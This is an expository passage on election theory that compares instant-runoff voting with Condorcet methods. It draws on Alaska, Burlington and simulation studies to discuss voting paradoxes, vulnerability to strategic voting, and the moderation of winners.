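The Alaska election also had a no-show paradox, in which some voters would have got a better result by not voting. If 5,400 of the people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had stayed home, Palin would have finished 236 votes behind Begich and been eliminated. Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 82,488 to 79,446, giving the absent voters their second choice instead of their last. Graham-Squire and McCune found no other no-show paradox among their 182 contests.

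Condorcet methods are also subject to the no-show paradox, in which a voter gains by abstaining. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, every Condorcet method allows such elections. His proof used 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) gives a proof with 12, found using software that checks logical constraints. It also presents a Condorcet method that avoids the paradox with up to 11 voters, so 12 is the minimum.

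An example with 100 voters shows how it happens:

| | 36 voters | 29 voters | 35 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | C | B |
| Second choice | C | B | D |
| Third choice | B | D | A |
| Fourth choice | D | A | C |

Suppose each of four candidates loses to at least one other. A's worst defeat is by 28 votes (to B and to D), B's is by 30 (to C), C's is by 42 and D's is by 100. Minimax elects A, whose worst defeat is the smallest. Now two more people vote, and both rank the candidates D, A, B, C. Their votes increase D's lead over A to 30 and reduce C's lead over B to 28, so minimax now elects B, although both new voters prefer A to B. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method also switch from A to B.

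Under a Condorcet method, a group of like-minded people can get a worse result by voting than by staying home only if there is a cycle either when they vote or when they don't. Suppose X is the Condorcet winner when they stay home, and Y is the Condorcet winner when they vote. Their ballots must have turned X's lead over Y into a lead for Y, so they prefer Y and got a better result by voting. Since cycles are rare in public elections, this paradox should be rare under Condorcet methods.

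With three candidates, a Condorcet method can avoid the no-show paradox. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) proved this for voters who rank every candidate. Among Condorcet methods whose result stays the same when every ballot is duplicated, they showed that only minimax and versions of it that break its ties are free of the paradox. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method give the same result as minimax in three-candidate races. Black's rule, Baldwin's rule and methods that use IRV when there is no Condorcet winner do not, so each can leave voters worse off for turning out.

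### When a second choice hurts the first

IRV guarantees later-no-harm, which no Condorcet method can do. The mathematician Douglas Woodall named the property, and *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) repeats his definition that adding a further preference to a ballot should not harm any candidate already on it. IRV complies because it considers a ballot's second choice only after the first choice has been eliminated.

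Suppose that Red, Purple and Blue run under a law that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses IRV. If Red's voters, who make up 45% of the electorate, rank Purple second, Purple beats both rivals and wins. If they rank only Red, Blue beats Purple by 30% to 25%, Purple beats Red by 55% to 45%, and Red beats Blue by 70% to 30%. There is then no Condorcet winner, so IRV is used, which eliminates Purple and elects Red. Red's voters therefore cause their favorite to lose if they honestly rank Purple second. To avoid this, nearly all of them would have to leave Purple off their ballots, because Purple still beats Blue if Red voters making up more than 5% of the electorate rank Purple second.

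A different completion rule can help in a particular case. Minimax would still elect Purple here, whose defeat by Blue is the smallest of the three. But no completion rule removes the problem entirely, as an election with nine voters shows:

1. Two voters rank only A, two only B and two only C. One ranks A then B, one B then C and one C then A.
2. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4 to 3. The three candidates are in identical positions, and the rule has to elect one of them. Say it elects A.
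3. The two voters who ranked only A now add C as their second choice. C beats B by 5 to 4 and still beats A by 4 to 3, so every Condorcet method must elect C.
4. A's supporters have therefore defeated A by ranking someone below A. If the rule had elected B or C, the same steps would work with the letters exchanged.

Purple loses under IRV because of this guarantee. Red's voters would make Purple the winner if the count used their second choices, but IRV doesn't count them, which keeps them from hurting Red. No voting method can both satisfy later-no-harm and always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so a city has to decide which to give up.

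*Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) argues for giving up the safeguards. It separates criteria meant to select the candidate who best reflects the popular will from those meant mainly to prevent manipulation, and it puts the no-show criterion and a truncation criterion similar to later-no-harm in the second group. It cites simulations in which minimax chose the best candidates despite violating both. Such simulations are only as good as their definition of "best", which is part of what the two camps disagree about. The argument about manipulation is stronger, and it also applies in IRV's favor. Graham-Squire and McCune consider it absurd to think voters would try to engineer a monotonicity or no-show paradox, which they could hardly foresee. Still, a voter can reasonably object to a rule under which turning out can hurt them, whether or not anybody planned it.

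### A majority of which voters?

Supporters of IRV and supporters of Condorcet methods both claim to elect majority winners, but incomplete ballots undermine both claims. In 95 of the 182 contests that Graham-Squire and McCune collected, the IRV winner finished with votes from less than half of all ballots cast. They call this a majoritarian failure, and it was by far the most common fault they found. The lowest share was 24.3%, in a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. None of the 182 contests had a first-round majority, so the rate of majoritarian failure across all IRV elections is lower.

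A Condorcet winner, like an IRV winner, can win with less than half of all ballots. They only need more votes than each rival among the voters who rank at least one of the two. Begich would have beaten Peltola with 47% of all ballots, because many of Palin's voters ranked neither of them, and Peltola won under IRV with 48%. In Burlington, Kiss won with about 48% of all ballots, while Montroll would have beaten Kiss with about 45%.

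Foley and Maskin define the Condorcet winner as the candidate whom a majority of voters prefer to each opponent. They call Begich the Condorcet winner, but their rounded figures put him ahead of Peltola by 46% to 43%, which is not a majority, so he does not meet their definition. If the principle of majority will were taken literally, neither Begich nor Peltola would have won.

Whether this matters depends on why voters leave candidates off their ballots. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that if voters do so because they are indifferent, there may be no candidate whom most voters support, in which case no method can find one. They still advise supporters of IRV to moderate their talk of majority rule, and the same advice applies to supporters of Condorcet methods.

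Some voters, however, cannot rank every candidate, because places such as Minneapolis limit the number of rankings. Where such limits prevented a full ranking, 57 of 72 winners (79%) lacked a majority of all ballots, compared with 38 of 110 (35%) elsewhere. Graham-Squire and McCune know of no mathematical reason for the limits. Lifting them would let more voters take part in the last round of an IRV count and in every comparison of a Condorcet count.

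## Which rule is harder to manipulate by insincere voting?

A voter manipulates an election when they get a better result by submitting a ranking that differs from their real preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more candidates, every rule that lets any candidate win and gives no single voter total control can sometimes be manipulated. IRV and Condorcet methods therefore differ only in which kinds of insincere voting can help a voter and how often.

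### Compromising and burying

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) distinguishes two basic strategies. Compromising means ranking a candidate higher than you sincerely would, to help that candidate win. Burying means ranking a candidate lower than you sincerely would, to help someone you like better win.

In Green-Armytage's example, 49% of voters rank a right-wing candidate first, a center-left candidate second and a far-left candidate last. Another 48% rank the center-left candidate first and split evenly over second place. The last 3% rank the far-left candidate first and the right-wing candidate last. Under plurality voting, the right-wing candidate wins by 49 to 48 unless the far-left voters compromise by voting for the center-left candidate. Under minimax, which elects the candidate with the smallest worst defeat, the center-left candidate wins if everyone is sincere.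 But if the 49% bury that candidate by ranking them last, the far-left candidate beats the center-left one by 52 to 48. The right-wing candidate then wins because their only loss, 51 to 49, is narrower than either rival's worst defeat.

Burying cannot work under IRV. A voter who ranks W, the likely winner, insincerely low to help X would rank X above W on a sincere ballot too, and IRV does not use the rankings below X until X is eliminated. IRV satisfies later-no-harm for the same reason.

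Compromising cannot work under a Condorcet method if sincere ballots produce a Condorcet winner. Suppose that winner is W and some voters prefer X. They already rank X above W, so moving X to the top of their ballots only changes how X compares with the other candidates, and W still beats everyone. Compromising can work when there is a cycle, because some majority then prefers another candidate to the winner and can elect that candidate by ranking them first.

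### The Alaska ballots under both rules

Alaska's special election of August 2022 was open to manipulation under either rule. Foley and Maskin work with these rounded percentages of all ballots:

| First choice | Next: Begich | Next: Peltola | Next: Palin | Nobody else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 25.5 | – | 2.5 | 13 | 41 |
| Palin | 18 | 2 | – | 11 | 31 |
| Begich | – | 8 | 14 | 6 | 28 |

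IRV elected Peltola. About 18% of voters ranked Palin first and Begich second. If voters making up 3 of those 18 percentage points had put Begich first, he would have led Palin by 31 to 28, Palin would have been eliminated, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 46 to 43. Those voters would have got their second choice instead of their last. Any switch of more than 1.5 points would have been enough. On the actual ballots, that means 2,583 of the 34,078 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second, or about 8%.

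Under a Condorcet method, Begich wins if everyone votes sincerely, and Peltola's supporters are the ones who can gain by voting insincerely. Sincere ballots from 25.5% of voters rank Peltola first and Begich second. Foley and Maskin suppose that 12 of those 25.5 percentage points insincerely rank Begich below Palin. Palin then beats Begich by 45.5% to 41.5%, Begich beats Peltola by 46% to 43%, and Peltola beats Palin by 49% to 45%. This creates a cycle, so the completion rule decides the winner. Under Black's rule, which falls back on the Borda count, Peltola wins with 200.5 Borda points per hundred voters to Palin's 200 and Begich's 199.5.

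The same arithmetic gives the number of buriers that other completion rules would require:

| Completion rule | Points of buriers that elect Peltola |
|---|---|
| IRV as a fallback, or bottom-two runoff | more than 10 |
| Black's rule | between 11 and 12.5 |
| Minimax by margins | more than 11.5 |
| Baldwin's rule | more than 11.75 |
| Minimax by winning votes | more than 12.5 |

The IRV fallback is the easiest to exploit here because IRV already favors Peltola, so her supporters need only create a cycle. Under Black's rule the strategy can backfire. If the buriers make up 13 points of the vote, Palin has the most Borda points and wins, although they like her least. The other rules put no upper limit on the number of buriers, because burying Begich doesn't affect Peltola's 49 to 45 lead over Palin. But the buriers have to be sure of that lead, because if Palin were narrowly ahead of Peltola,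 burying Begich would make Palin the Condorcet winner.

Burying would have taken about seven times as many voters as compromising. On the actual ballots, Peltola's supporters would have needed at least 18,799 buriers to reverse Begich's lead over Palin, compared with 2,583 compromisers. Opponents who knew about the burying in advance could also have countered it. Against 12 points of buriers, just over 2 points of Palin's voters could have made Begich the Condorcet winner again by ranking him first.

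Compromising under IRV would have elected the candidate who beat both rivals, while burying under a Condorcet method would have defeated him.

### A completion rule designed against burying

Foley and Maskin accept that burying is a real weakness of Condorcet methods and recommend a completion rule that Maskin designed with Robinette to prevent it. The rule gives each candidate a diversity score, the number of different rankings that put that candidate first, counting only rankings that at least 5% of voters submit. It then works as follows:

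1. Elect the Condorcet winner if there is one.
2. Otherwise drop the candidate with the lowest diversity score. If candidates tie for lowest, drop the one with the fewest first choices.
3. Repeat with the remaining candidates.

The idea is that a middle candidate's supporters disagree about second place, while supporters of a candidate at either end mostly agree. In Alaska, three rankings with Begich first pass the 5% cutoff (Begich then Palin, Begich then Peltola, and Begich alone). Only two rankings pass for Palin and two for Peltola, because few of either candidate's voters ranked the other second.

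If 12 points of Peltola's supporters bury Begich, they add a third ranking to Peltola's score. Palin still has two, so she is eliminated, and Begich beats Peltola by 46 to 43. The buriers gain nothing, and the result is the same even if all 25.5 points take part.

Maskin and Robinette (2024), in *Election Methods and Strategic Voting*, prove a general version of this result for a slightly different rule, which looks first for a majority of first choices instead of a Condorcet winner. They show that no group can gain by voting insincerely if every voter's sincere ranking fits a left-right line, some voters hold each ranking the line allows, and all members of the group submit the same insincere ranking. They also prove that no rule with the usual fairness properties can offer this protection for a wider set of preferences. The theorem still holds with some incomplete ballots and a few that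 don't fit the line.

The assumption about a single insincere ranking is necessary. In Maskin and Robinette's example, Bernie Sanders has 46% of first choices, Donald Trump 29% and Michael Bloomberg 25%, and Bloomberg would beat either of the others. If some Sanders voters submit Sanders, Trump, Bloomberg and others submit Trump, Sanders, Bloomberg, all three candidates have a diversity score of two. Bloomberg is then eliminated because he has the fewest first choices, and Sanders wins. Maskin and Robinette reply that voters would find it hard to coordinate this and risky to rank Trump first. The Alaska figures support their point about the risk. To give Palin a third ranking above the cutoff, Peltola supporters making up at least 3% of voters would have had to put Palin first, which would have turned Peltola's 49 to 45 lead over Palin into a 46 to 48 deficit.

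A bigger weakness is the 5% cutoff. Foley and Maskin report that in all 100 state and federal contests with three or more candidates in Alaska and Maine, the ballots fitted the line well enough for the rule to resist strategy. But this is a weak test, because they chose the cutoff by looking at election data from the same two states. The protection in Alaska also depends on the voters who ranked only Begich, who made up just under 6% of the total. If about 1,850 of those 11,262 voters had marked a second choice, the Begich-only ranking would have fallen below the cutoff. Begich would then have tied with Palin for the lowest diversity score and been eliminated for having fewer first choices, so the same burying strategy would have defeated him.

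The rule is also hard to explain. An official would have to tell Palin's supporters that she was eliminated, despite having more first choices than Begich, because only two rankings with her first had reached 5% of ballots. Explaining why the rule counts rankings would take a further argument about the political spectrum. In a cycle without an agreed middle candidate, the scores may not distinguish the candidates. On the Minneapolis Ward 2 ballots, reduced to the last three candidates, all nine rankings pass the cutoff and each candidate scores three, so the rule eliminates Gordon and elects Worlobah, as IRV did. With five candidates, voters can submit 205 different rankings, and few would reach 5%. The rule therefore suits a final of three candidates, as Foley and Maskin propose. They leave each state to decide whether the risk of burying justifies the extra complexity.

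### How often compromising could have worked

Graham-Squire and McCune searched their 182 American IRV contests for cases in which compromising could have changed the winner. In these cases, a losing candidate would have won if some of the voters who preferred that candidate to the winner had ranked the candidate first. They list seven such contests, or 3.8%: the Burlington, Alaska and Minneapolis Ward 2 races, the 2008 race for Pierce County executive, Oakland's 2010 mayoral race, a 2016 council race in Berkeley and a 2017 council race in Minneapolis. The number of voters needed ranged from 130 in Berkeley to about 15,000 in Pierce County.

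In the Burlington, Alaska and Ward 2 races, compromising would have worked even if every voter who preferred the losing candidate to the winner had joined in, because a majority of voters with a preference favored the loser. In the other four, IRV had elected the Condorcet winner, and compromising would have replaced that winner only if the right number of voters had taken part. In Pierce County, 27,661 voters ranked Bunney first, Goings second and McCarthy, the winner, last. Goings would have won if between 14,792 and 26,481 of them had ranked Goings first instead. If more had switched, Bunney would have been eliminated instead of McCarthy, and McCarthy would still have won. Voters could hardly have calculated that range in advance.

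Graham-Squire and McCune think the August 2022 election in Alaska was the only one in which voters might have made the right strategic calculation. There were only three candidates, and Palin was nationally known and polarizing, so her supporters could have guessed that she would lose to Peltola and that Begich had a better chance of winning the seat for Republicans. Few of them seem to have voted on that basis.

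The November 2022 election for the same seat provides a second test, because voters then had the August result, which was better information than any poll. Palin's lead over Begich in first choices hardly changed, so few of her supporters seem to have moved to him. Graham-Squire and McCune take this as a sign that IRV is hard to manipulate in practice. It is reasonable evidence that voters don't compromise readily under IRV, but the totals could also be similar if voters moved in both directions. Compromising would not have helped in November, because Peltola was by then the Condorcet winner. The rerun also cannot show whether voters would bury, since burying gains nothing under IRV.

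### Simulated plots

In simulations based on a survey of American voters and two mathematical models, Green-Armytage found that IRV was the least vulnerable of eight rules to strategic voting overall. Plurality voting, which American voters already use, was the most vulnerable to compromising. IRV has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) tested 54 voting rules in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*. Their largest data source was the Politbarometer, a regular German survey in which people rate politicians on a scale. They used its responses to build 126,637 artificial three-candidate elections. They counted an election as safe if no group of voters of any size could change their votes to get a result they all preferred. They also recorded how often sincere voting elected the candidate with the highest total rating.

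| Rule | Safe from manipulation | Elects highest-rated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| IRV | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise IRV | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Minimax | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| Baldwin's rule | 84.4% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Black's rule | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| Borda count | 62.3% | 95.4% |

IRV and the combined rule, a Condorcet method that falls back on IRV, have the same safety score, and Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that this is always true with three candidates. Suppose nobody can manipulate an IRV election. Then no majority prefers another candidate to the winner, because that majority could all rank its candidate first and win. Ties aside, the IRV winner is therefore also the Condorcet winner. Voters who prefer someone else already rank that person above the winner, so they cannot reverse the comparison, and the election is safe under the combined rule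 too. They also prove the converse, that whenever a group can manipulate IRV, some group can manipulate the combined rule. In Alaska, for example, Palin's supporters could have manipulated IRV by compromising, and Peltola's could have manipulated the combined rule by burying.

The combined rule was the easiest completion rule to exploit in Alaska, yet it is among the safest overall. A Condorcet winner with more than a third of the first choices explains the difference. In a three-way race, no plot can defeat such a candidate under IRV:

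1. The voters who rank the Condorcet winner first have no reason to join a plot, so that candidate still has more than a third and reaches the last two.
2. If the plotters' candidate is the other finalist, the Condorcet winner still wins, because the plotters were already on the other side of that comparison.
3. If the other finalist is someone else, the plotters' candidate has already gone out.

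Green-Armytage and colleagues' result implies that the combined rule is then safe as well. Begich lacked this protection because he had only 28% of first choices. Minimax doesn't offer it. In Green-Armytage's example above, the center-left candidate lost to burying despite having 48% of first choices.

Later work reaches the same ranking with more candidates. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, notes that in earlier studies IRV and some of its variants consistently resisted manipulation better than other well-known rules, on both real and artificial ballots. The paper generalizes the one-third condition to any number of candidates and models an electorate in which one ranking is more common than the rest. As the number of voters grows, the chance that a coalition could manipulate IRV falls to zero, even if that ranking is only slightly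 more common. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, extends the model to the other standard ranked rules. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method form a family with nearly identical vulnerability, and Black's rule belongs to another. The model correctly predicted the order of most rules by vulnerability on ballot data from FairVote and film ratings from Netflix.

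All these scores measure whether a group of voters could gain by voting insincerely, assuming they know how everyone else will vote. *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (Darlington 2018), a defense of minimax, examines a simpler tactic called burying, in which a camp ranks its main opponent last. Darlington simulated 100,000 elections with five candidates, 1,000 voters and a Condorcet winner. In each, every voter who preferred the main challenger to the winner ranked the winner last.

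| Result after the burying | Minimax | Condorcet winner, otherwise IRV |
|---|---|---|
| The sincere winner still won | 34.1% | 60.5% |
| The main challenger won | 32.7% | 15.7% |
| Another candidate won | 33.1% | 23.8% |

Under minimax, the plotters changed the winner in about two thirds of the elections, but in half of those elections the new winner was neither of the two main candidates. On average, the plotters then rated the new winner below the one they had defeated. Darlington concludes that voters would have little incentive to bury under either rule. He therefore prefers minimax, because it chose better-rated winners than the combined rule in his simulated cycles. He adds that a campaign would need to recruit so many buriers that word would get out and put off other voters.

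Darlington's argument about publicity is plausible, but his simulation understates the danger because its plotters bury whether or not it is likely to help. A real campaign could limit burying to races where polls showed its candidate safely ahead of the third candidate. Alaska under minimax would have been one, since Peltola would have won even if everyone who ranked Begich second had buried him.

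In small committees, Condorcet methods may be harder to manipulate than IRV. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to cast one insincere vote in elections with 5 to 21 voters. The networks were given only partial information, such as which candidate would win each head-to-head comparison. Overall, minimax and Split Cycle, another Condorcet method, were the hardest to exploit. IRV was also hard to exploit with partial information, but a voter who knew every ballot could gain more under IRV than under some of the other rules. Black's rule was easy to exploit because of its Borda fallback. These results matter for a board choosing its chair, but a single vote almost never decides a city election, so studies of groups of insincere voters are a better guide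 there.

### What real voters would do

Governments have hardly ever used a Condorcet method, so there is almost no record of how voters and parties behave under one. Green-Armytage and colleagues note that the long-run effects of burying are poorly understood because the systems in common use (plurality voting, runoffs and IRV) give nobody a reason to do it. Ballots from IRV elections can't show how people would vote under a Condorcet method, and Foley and Maskin acknowledge that even strategic voting under IRV has had little close study.

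Large-scale burying would at least be visible in published ballots. In August 2022, when burying Begich could gain nothing, 6% of Peltola's voters ranked Palin second. For burying to succeed under a Condorcet count, that share would have had to reach about 31%.

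## Would Condorcet voting change who runs and who wins?

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elected the Condorcet winner in about 99% of the American contests that researchers have checked, but those counts cover only the candidates who ran. Supporters of Condorcet methods reply that centrists who expect IRV to eliminate them never enter. In Graham-Squire and McCune's collection of 181 contests, IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two, or 1.1%. If a centrist who would have been the Condorcet winner had stayed out of 10 of the others for this reason, the true number of failures would be 12, or 6.6%. Nobody knows the real number, because ballots do not record people who decided not to run.

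### Centrists who stayed out

Foley and Maskin name three senators who they think decided against running for reelection because they were likely to lose: Rob Portman of Ohio in 2022, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona in 2024. Portman, a traditional Republican, retired. Had he run again, a rival with Trump's support would probably have beaten him in the Republican primary, which JD Vance won with that support. Sinema, who won her seat as a Democrat and later became an independent, faced a more progressive challenger, Ruben Gallego, and did not run again.

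In their Ohio example, Portman runs as an independent against Vance and the Democrat Tim Ryan. IRV eliminates Portman first, although he beats Vance head to head by 54 to 46. These figures are conjecture, not poll results.

Portman's lead over Vance assumes that all of Ryan's voters rank Portman second. Portman starts with 16 points and needs more than 30 of Ryan's 38 to pass Vance's 46, so about 79% of Ryan's voters would have to rank him second. In Alaska's special election of August 2022, only 63% of Mary Peltola's voters ranked Nick Begich, the less extreme Republican, second, and 6% ranked Sarah Palin second. If Ryan's voters had behaved the same way, Vance would have beaten Portman by about 48 to 40. Vance would then have been the Condorcet winner, and both rules would have elected him.

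These senators' decisions are also imperfect evidence against IRV, because their states elect senators by plurality voting after party primaries. They show that centrists give up under that system. Foley and Maskin infer that centrists would also give up under IRV, which is plausible but untested. Begich in Alaska and Andy Montroll in Burlington did run under IRV, though their defeats may have discouraged others.

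### The Texas Senate race of 2026

In *Condorcet Voting and the Cornyn-Paxton Race*, written before the election, Foley argued that Senator John Cornyn of Texas was almost certainly the Condorcet winner. Cornyn, a traditional conservative, faced a Republican primary challenge from Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general and a Trump loyalist. Democrats would help Cornyn beat Paxton among all Texas voters, and polls had him beating Colin Allred, then the likely Democratic nominee. But Cornyn would probably come third in first choices, so IRV would eliminate him. Foley expected Paxton to win the seat, and thought Cornyn would feel less pressure to move toward Trump if Texas used a Condorcet method.

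Paxton did beat Cornyn in the Republican runoff in May (Birenbaum, Guo and Martinez, 2026, *Ken Paxton defeats John Cornyn in Texas U.S. Senate GOP runoff*). But the Democrats nominated James Talarico, not Allred, and Talarico won in November. He is the first Democrat Texas has elected to the Senate since 1988, according to *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026).

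Cornyn may not have been the Condorcet winner either. *Talarico Needs Fresher Ideas to Win Swing Voters* (McCloskey, 2026) cites a poll from shortly before the runoff that had Talarico ahead of Cornyn by 44% to 41% and ahead of Paxton by 46% to 41%. If the poll was right about both matchups, Talarico was the Condorcet winner and Texas elected him without changing its rules. If Cornyn would have closed the three-point gap, the Republican runoff eliminated the Condorcet winner. The poll supports Foley's view that Cornyn was the stronger Republican in a general election, though only by two points.

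A Condorcet count in November would not have helped Cornyn by itself, because he was no longer on the ballot. Social Impact Review argues that partisan primaries eliminate the candidates with the broadest appeal. Foley and Maskin's proposed open primary could keep such candidates in the race. Part of the change they hope for would therefore come from the primary, which a state could also combine with IRV.

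### Why a centrist might not bother

The most detailed version of the argument about entry comes from Atkinson and Ganz, in *Robust Electoral Competition*. They compare two parties to two neighboring pizza shops. If one shop stops competing on price, the other can raise its prices too, unless a third shop can open. In the same way, when one party stops courting the middle voter, the other has less need to do so, unless a centrist could enter and win. They give this example of an electorate in which IRV offers a centrist no such chance:

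| | 35% of voters | 20% of voters | 5% of voters | 40% of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Left | Center | Center | Right |
| Second choice | Center | Left | Right | Center |
| Third choice | Right | Right | Left | Left |

IRV eliminates Center, who has 25% of first choices, and Left then beats Right by 55 to 45. A Condorcet method would elect Center, who would beat Left by 65 to 35 and Right by 60 to 40 head to head. If both parties know that IRV would eliminate a centrist, they can ignore the threat of one. They could not ignore it under a Condorcet method, which might push them toward the middle even if no centrist ever ran.

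Atkinson and Ganz also give an example in which the centrist wins under IRV, but that centrist leads on first choices and would win under plurality voting too. They do not work through cases in which the centrist is second on first choices and wins under IRV but not under plurality voting. For example, if Left has 25%, Center 30% and Right 45%, Right wins under plurality voting. Under IRV, Left is eliminated and its voters move to Center, who wins by 55% to 45%. IRV therefore gives centrists who can reach second place a reason to run, and a Condorcet method also gives one to centrists who would finish third on first choices.

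How often a centrist would finish third depends on how voters are spread. Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, place voters on a line with the median voter at 0, put a moderate candidate there, and draw one opponent at random from the voters on each side. A version with voters between −1 and 1 shows the effect of polarization:

1. If the opponents stand at −*l* and *r*, the moderate is the first choice of everyone between −*l*/2 and *r*/2. When voters are evenly spread, that is (*l* + *r*)/4 of the electorate.
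2. The moderate wins under IRV whenever they reach the last two.
3. With random opponents, this happens exactly one time in three.
4. Now move half of the voters who are within 1/2 of the center to the outer half of their own side. The moderate's share can never exceed 25%, and each opponent has at least 37.5%, so the moderate always loses.

A Condorcet method elects the moderate every time in both electorates, provided that voters rank all three candidates.

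Polarization doesn't always hurt the moderate under IRV. If only the voters who are already far from the center become more extreme, the opponents also become more extreme on average, and the moderate gains first choices. The effect depends on whether voters are leaving the middle. Atkinson and Ganz cite surveys by the Pew Research Center, in which the share of Republicans more conservative than the median Democrat rose from 64% in 1994 to 95% in 2017, and the share of Democrats more liberal than the median Republican rose from 70% to 97%. These figures show that the parties have separated, but not that the middle has emptied, because they would look the same if people in the middle had simply sorted themselves into the party closer to their views.

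Atkinson and Ganz find that a moderate who can choose a position has to choose a more extreme one as polarization grows. In *Politics Transformed?*, Buisseret and Prato (2022) model the main candidates as choosing platforms too, either to mobilize core supporters or to attract undecided voters. In their model, ranked-choice voting makes platforms more polarized than plurality voting does when few voters are engaged, partisan attachments are strong, and one candidate has more core supporters than another. This result weakens the claim that IRV moderates politics, but it does not show that Condorcet voting would do better, because they do not test a Condorcet method.

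### A simulation of every state

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, set out to measure how far from the center each rule's winners would stand. They used the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. McCune and colleagues, who later rebuilt the model, describe it as follows:

1. Draw a line from −0.5 (left) to 0.5 (right) and divide it into five equal parts. Strong Democrats go in the leftmost part, other Democrats and people who lean Democratic in the next, and people who identify with neither party in the middle. Republicans go on the right in the same way.
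2. For each state, place 100,000 simulated voters on the line in the proportions the survey shows.
3. Choose four of those voters at random to be the candidates. Four is the number that Alaska's primary sends to the general election.
4. Have every voter rank all four candidates from nearest to farthest.
5. Record how far the IRV winner and the Condorcet winner are from the median voter, then repeat with new candidates.

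The Condorcet winners were closer to the median voter in every state, and the gap was largest in polarized states such as Arizona. McCune and colleagues report 100,000 repetitions per state, while Foley reports 250,000 in a summary on Election Law Blog.

The direction of that result was certain in advance. When every voter ranks candidates by distance, Black's theorem guarantees that the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favorite, here the nearest of the four. No rule could choose a closer candidate, so the simulation measures only the size of the gap. In McCune and colleagues' reconstruction with complete ballots, the average distance from the median voter is 0.101 for Condorcet winners, 0.142 for IRV winners and 0.197 for plurality winners. IRV winners are about 41% farther from the median voter than Condorcet winners, broadly in line with what Atkinson and colleagues found.

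### The same model with incomplete ballots

McCune and colleagues changed how they placed voters, because a strong Democrat is not necessarily far to the left. They used people's descriptions of themselves on a seven-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, which formed three clusters in most states. They also made a more polarized version with two clusters by moving many moderate voters toward the party they identified with.

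They then added features of real elections, first separately and then together, in 100,000 simulated elections per state for each set-up. Their settings for four candidates were:

- **Distance-based truncation:** voters leave out any candidate more than 0.26 away.
- **Random truncation:** 34% of voters rank one candidate and 20% rank two, whatever their views.
- **Abstention:** voters stay home if no candidate is within 0.14.
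- **Uncertainty:** each voter misjudges each candidate's position by up to 0.14.

The first two settings roughly match the share of voters who rank a single candidate in real American contests. The last has no such basis. These are the average distances from the median voter across all states, with four candidates and the two-cluster electorate:

| Model | Condorcet | IRV | Bucklin | Borda | Plurality |
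|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ballots | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.197 |
| Distance-based truncation | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.137 | 0.157 | 0.197 |
| Random truncation | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.197 |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 0.155 | 0.158 | 0.203 |
| Uncertainty | 0.101 | 0.141 | 0.104 | 0.112 | 0.212 |
| Distance-based truncation, abstention and uncertainty | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.203 |

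The gap between Condorcet and IRV falls from 41% to 3% with distance-based truncation and to 6% with all three features. It narrows because Condorcet winners become almost as extreme as IRV winners, who hardly move when voters leave distant candidates off their ballots. A centrist beats each opponent with the help of voters on the opposite side from that opponent, and in this model many of those voters are too far from the centrist to rank them. Uncertainty about positions makes almost no difference.

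With all three features in place, Bucklin voting, which adds lower choices until someone has a majority, had the most moderate winners in 29 states, the Borda count in 21 and IRV in Vermont, counting the District of Columbia as a state. The Condorcet method did not have the most moderate winners in any state. These results assume that voters rank sincerely, but the Borda count is among the easiest rules to manipulate by burying a rival.

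The results vary by state. Each cell below gives the Condorcet winner's distance, then the IRV winner's, again with four candidates and two clusters.

| State | Complete ballots | Distance-based truncation | All three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 0.097 / 0.132 | 0.128 / 0.139 | 0.132 / 0.163 |
| California | 0.088 / 0.124 | 0.122 / 0.128 | 0.140 / 0.144 |
| Michigan | 0.134 / 0.189 | 0.201 / 0.201 | 0.239 / 0.258 |
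| South Carolina | 0.105 / 0.155 | 0.152 / 0.157 | 0.195 / 0.207 |
| Vermont | 0.059 / 0.067 | 0.069 / 0.070 | 0.077 / 0.077 |

In Michigan, truncation alone eliminates the difference. Alaska is an important exception because it is the only one of the five that already elects its officials from a field of four by IRV. With all three features in place, its IRV winners are still 23% farther from the median than its Condorcet winners.

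The number of candidates also affects how much of the gap disappears. These figures give how much farther out the average IRV winner is than the average Condorcet winner:

| Electorate | Candidates | Complete ballots | All three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 4 | 41% | 6% |
| Two clusters | 3 | 16% | 10% |
| Three clusters | 4 | 30% | 8% |
| Three clusters | 3 | 11% | 3% |

In a three-candidate final of the kind Foley and Maskin propose, with a polarized electorate, the advantage of a Condorcet method starts out much smaller, but a larger share of it remains.

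### Why voters stop ranking

The gap between IRV and Condorcet winners depends mostly on why voters leave candidates off their ballots. If they do so at random, IRV winners are still 18% farther from the median than Condorcet winners. If they leave off candidates whose views are too far from their own, the difference nearly disappears. McCune and colleagues know of no thorough study of the question.

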